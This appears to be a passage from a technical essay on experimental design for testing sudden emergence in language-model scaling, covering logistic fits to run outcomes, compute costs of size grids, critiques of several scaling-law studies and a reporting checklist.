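A developer who can afford 20 runs could train every model at a different size. If outcomes fall into two clusters, some larger models will fail where smaller ones succeeded. When two neighbouring sizes have nearly the same success probability *q*, the chance that the smaller model succeeds and the larger one fails is about *q*(1 − *q*), or 25% where half of all runs succeed. Moving the sizes closer together does not reduce this chance, so a finer grid adds more dips, each as deep as the gap between the clusters.

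In the earlier illustration of random success, a curve averages 0.44 dips with five model sizes, 1.2 with nine and 2.8 with 17. If scores instead varied only slightly around a smooth average, the dips would be small and a line through the points would still be informative.

The dips look untidy, but the runs behind them contain the information needed to estimate how success depends on size. Record each run *i* as *yᵢ* = 1 for a success or 0 for a failure, and let *xᵢ* be the logarithm of its size. A logistic fit assumes that the success probability *qᵢ* follows the S-shaped curve used earlier for scores, and finds the midpoint *m* and steepness *k* that make the observed results most likely, by maximizing

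Σ [*yᵢ* ln *qᵢ* + (1 − *yᵢ*) ln(1 − *qᵢ*)].

Every run helps to estimate the same two numbers. A failed run at 3 billion parameters also lowers the estimated success probability at 2.5 and 3.5 billion, so no single size needs many runs.

This method estimates the midpoint of a rise more precisely than its width. Let *w* be the width, measured between the sizes where 10% and 90% of runs succeed. Suppose the runs are spread evenly over the whole rise, with *n* of them between those two sizes. In large samples, the standard error is about 0.48*w*/√*n* for the midpoint and 1.16*w*/√*n* for the width. With *n* = 20 and a width of one decade, the standard error is a factor of about 1.3 for the midpoint and about a quarter of a decade for the width. Halving either error takes four times as many runs.

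With very few runs, the fitted curve can be badly misleading. If every model that succeeds is larger than every model that fails, the best-fitting curve is infinitely steep. In the same illustration, this would happen for the 57% of five-size curves that show one clean jump, even though the true rise is gradual. Confidence limits are more informative than the best fit. For example, if five models, each twice the size of the last, produce two failures followed by three successes, the results are still compatible with a rise spread over a hundredfold range of sizes. This is based on a likelihood-ratio test, which is only rough for so few runs.

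The logistic fit also assumes that success becomes steadily more likely with size, but Zhao and colleagues' counting models became less reliable as they grew wider. Repeated runs at a few sizes can reveal such a reversal and show whether the scores form two clusters. It is therefore safer to combine the two designs than to use either alone, with one run at most sizes and ten or more at two or three others. Researchers should choose the score that counts as a success beforehand, because changing it afterwards can shift the threshold size.

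### What would it cost?

Training compute is approximately 6*ND* floating-point operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. A common rule sets *D* at 20*N*, so compute grows with the square of model size, and a model half as large needs a quarter of the compute. On this basis, Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million or 1,024 with 34 million.

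If each size on a long grid is *r* times the one below it, the cost of the whole grid, measured in runs of the largest model, is

1 + 1/*r*² + 1/*r*⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 1/*r*²).

The table gives illustrative amounts of compute under this rule. Its last column assumes that every model trains on the same amount of text, so compute grows only in proportion to size and the small models take a larger share of the total.

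| Spacing ratio | Cost of the grid if text grows with size | Cost if all models get the same text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| 1.7 | 1.53 | 2.4 |
| 1.41 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 1.2 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

Replacing tenfold gaps with twofold ones thus adds only about a third of the compute of one top-size run, if the amount of training text grows with model size. OpenAI trained all the GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens, so the last column applies to them. Filling the gap between 13 and 175 billion parameters with four evenly spaced models, of about 22, 37, 62 and 104 billion, would have taken 1.3 times as much compute as training the largest model. If the amount of text had grown with size, it would have taken about half as much compute as the largest model. Neither figure includes the work of finding good settings for each new size.

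Repeated runs take little compute only at small model sizes. If training text grows in proportion to model size, ten seeds at one-eighth of the largest size take 10/64, or 16%, of the compute of one run at the largest size. At half the largest size, ten seeds take as much compute as 2.5 of the largest runs, and the 29 runs needed to rule out a success probability of 10% would take as much as more than seven.

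The compute needed to check a threshold depends mainly on where it lies. Suppose a rise takes place between one-sixteenth and one-quarter of the largest size. Ten runs at each of five sizes, each 1.41 times the last, would span that range and use about as much compute as 1.2 runs at the largest size. If the same rise took place between one-quarter of the largest size and the largest size, those 50 runs would use as much compute as about 19 runs at the largest size. Developers can realistically test a claim of sudden emergence when the threshold is well below the largest model they can train. The early MMLU claims for GPT-3 and Gopher depended on the largest model in each family, where testing takes the most compute.

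### Advice from research on predicting loss

Planning guides for scaling experiments usually aim to predict a large model's loss from smaller models, rather than to test for sudden emergence. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) collected training records from 485 models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. They call five models "a safe bet" and say that more would make the results more robust. They recommend spending extra runs on new sizes before repeating a size with new seeds, but leave open how best to space the sizes.

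This is sensible advice for loss, because the shape of the curve is largely known. Choshen and colleagues use a formula with five constants, and find that three combinations of them account for 99.5% of the variation between model families, so a few models are enough to fit the curve. Random seeds change the loss by up to about 4%, and adding a model at a new size helps average out those changes and also shows more about the effect of size. One bad run can still make forecasts worse, as the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model did in some cases. The researchers could not identify it as an outlier by cross-validation, which checks how well the other models predict each one.

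Even a 4% change in loss can move a threshold considerably. In the earlier illustration, where the turning point is at a loss of 2.2, a 4% reduction requires a model about 1.9 times as large. A loss forecast that is off by 10% would still be useful for many decisions, but that error corresponds to a sevenfold difference in model size.

Choshen and colleagues' preference for new sizes applies to emergence if scores are already improving across the tested sizes, runs of the same size form one cluster, and the aim is to estimate the average score. It partly applies when each run either succeeds or fails, because a logistic fit can pool single runs from many sizes. It does not apply to the claim that smaller models cannot do a task, because testing that claim requires repeated runs at one size. Five models are also too few if the whole rise occurs between two of them.

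Some of their other advice is riskier in a test for sudden emergence. They suggest making the models' training settings as different as possible, which helps average out errors in loss, but a change of settings between two neighbouring sizes could produce the jump. They also find that the first 30% of a model's training is often enough to predict its final loss, but a run can learn a skill abruptly after that point.

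Lourie and colleagues conclude that a few widely separated model sizes are far more informative for forecasting than many close ones. They analyse a straight line fitted to the logarithm of loss at four evenly spaced sizes and extended one step further. The forecast is a weighted sum of the four measurements, with weights of −½, 0, ½ and 1 from smallest to largest, so the second size has no effect on it. They use only three sizes (4, 34 and 134 million parameters) to compare two transformer designs.

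A model in the middle of the size range adds little to an estimate of slope if the line is assumed to be straight, but it is essential for checking that assumption. In the PaLM measure of discontinuity, for example, the middle score has the most weight. A set of model sizes that is efficient for forecasting loss can therefore be nearly useless for testing whether a rise is sudden. Lourie and colleagues trained hundreds of runs at some sizes, but these are no substitute for repeated seeds because they kept the seeds fixed and varied the training settings.

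### A four-size ladder

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a ladder of small models to predict the task performance of two larger models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, from the openly documented OLMo 2 family. The ladder had four sizes (190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters), each trained on four amounts of text, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter, for 16 runs in total. These runs together used less than 1% of the compute for the two larger models. About 69% of the ladder's compute went into the 1.3-billion-parameter models.

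Bhagia and colleagues predicted a loss for each task from model size and the amount of training text, then converted that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. On four of the eight tasks, including MMLU, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy for both large models. The average error over all eight tasks was about 4 points.

To get these results, they scored MMLU by comparing the model's loss on the full text of each possible answer. They report that the ability to answer by choosing an option letter emerges only once a model has several billion parameters. The ladder stops at 1.3 billion and the first target has 6.9 billion, so this ability emerges somewhere in an untested 5.4-fold gap. Performance on the same questions can therefore be predictable with full-text scoring but appear emergent with option letters, and an accurate forecast for the first format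 gives no information about how sharply performance rises in the second.

Testing sizes inside the gap would take fairly little compute. Training two models with 2.6 and 5.2 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter would use about 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs in total, compared with 5.2 × 10²¹ for the ladder. The target models trained on far more text per parameter, though, so models trained this way might learn the letter format at a different size than the target models did.

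The upper end of the S-shaped curve is also an assumption. Bhagia and colleagues added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy, partly because the small models were too weak at some tasks to show where accuracy would level off. Adding this point can make a forecast more stable, but it provides no evidence about how accuracy rises beyond the range of the small models.

### Choosing the next run

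Two studies from 2026 automate the choice of scaling experiments. In *Spend Less, Fit Better*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) start with a batch of cheap runs and find several scaling laws that fit them. They then repeatedly choose the run expected to most reduce uncertainty about the large models relative to its cost. On eight sets of existing experiments, the method was often nearly as accurate as fitting all the data, at about 10% of the training cost. It was sometimes more accurate, because including many small runs can make an imperfect formula fit large models less well.

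Li and colleagues warn that the method may be less reliable if an abrupt change is neither visible in the early runs nor allowed for in the formula. This is the situation before an ability emerges. If all the low-compute models score near zero and every candidate formula extends that flat line, their predictions agree and give no basis for testing the gap where the rise occurs.

In *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*, Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026) save compute by stopping some runs early. They give every model the same small amount of compute, keep the most promising models, and repeat with a larger amount. In one version, they use a statistical model to predict each run's future loss so that they don't drop large models that start slowly too soon. The approach used up to 98.7% less compute than exhaustive training and still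 gave accurate scaling laws for loss.

Stopping runs early would distort an emergence study, because a run that would have learned a skill late would count as a failure. Its overall loss might not show that the skill was about to appear, so a run should count as a failure only after it completes its full planned training.

Choosing runs one at a time can still help if the formula allows for a threshold. A developer can fit a logistic curve to the successes and failures so far and use it to choose the most informative model sizes for the next runs. The best sizes for locating the curve's midpoint are those where about half of runs should succeed. To estimate the midpoint and the width together, the standard statistical result is to split the runs between sizes with expected success rates of about 18% and 82%. The first estimates will be poor, so it is wise to keep a few runs at other sizes.

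### A reporting checklist

Readers can judge a scaling result only if researchers report how they got it. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that many did not give the number of data points behind each fitted law. Among those that did, the number ranged from 4 to several hundred and was usually below 50. Only 17 papers provided their scores or model checkpoints. The survey proposes a checklist for scaling laws that includes the number of models, their range of sizes and the way researchers counted parameters. For a claim of sudden emergence, a report should give:

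- the exact claim, including the threshold size *N* or the factor *r* within which the rise takes place;
- every size trained, the spacing ratios around the rise, and anything else that changed between sizes, such as proportions, training text or settings;
- the number of runs at each size, what the seed changed, and the score of every run, including failed ones;
- the number of test questions, the scoring rule, and how many tasks and curves the researchers examined before choosing this one;
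- the score that counts as a success, and whether the researchers fixed it in advance;
- confidence limits for the transition width, and for the success probability just below and just above the threshold;
- whether the failed runs completed their training, and when the successful ones learned the task.
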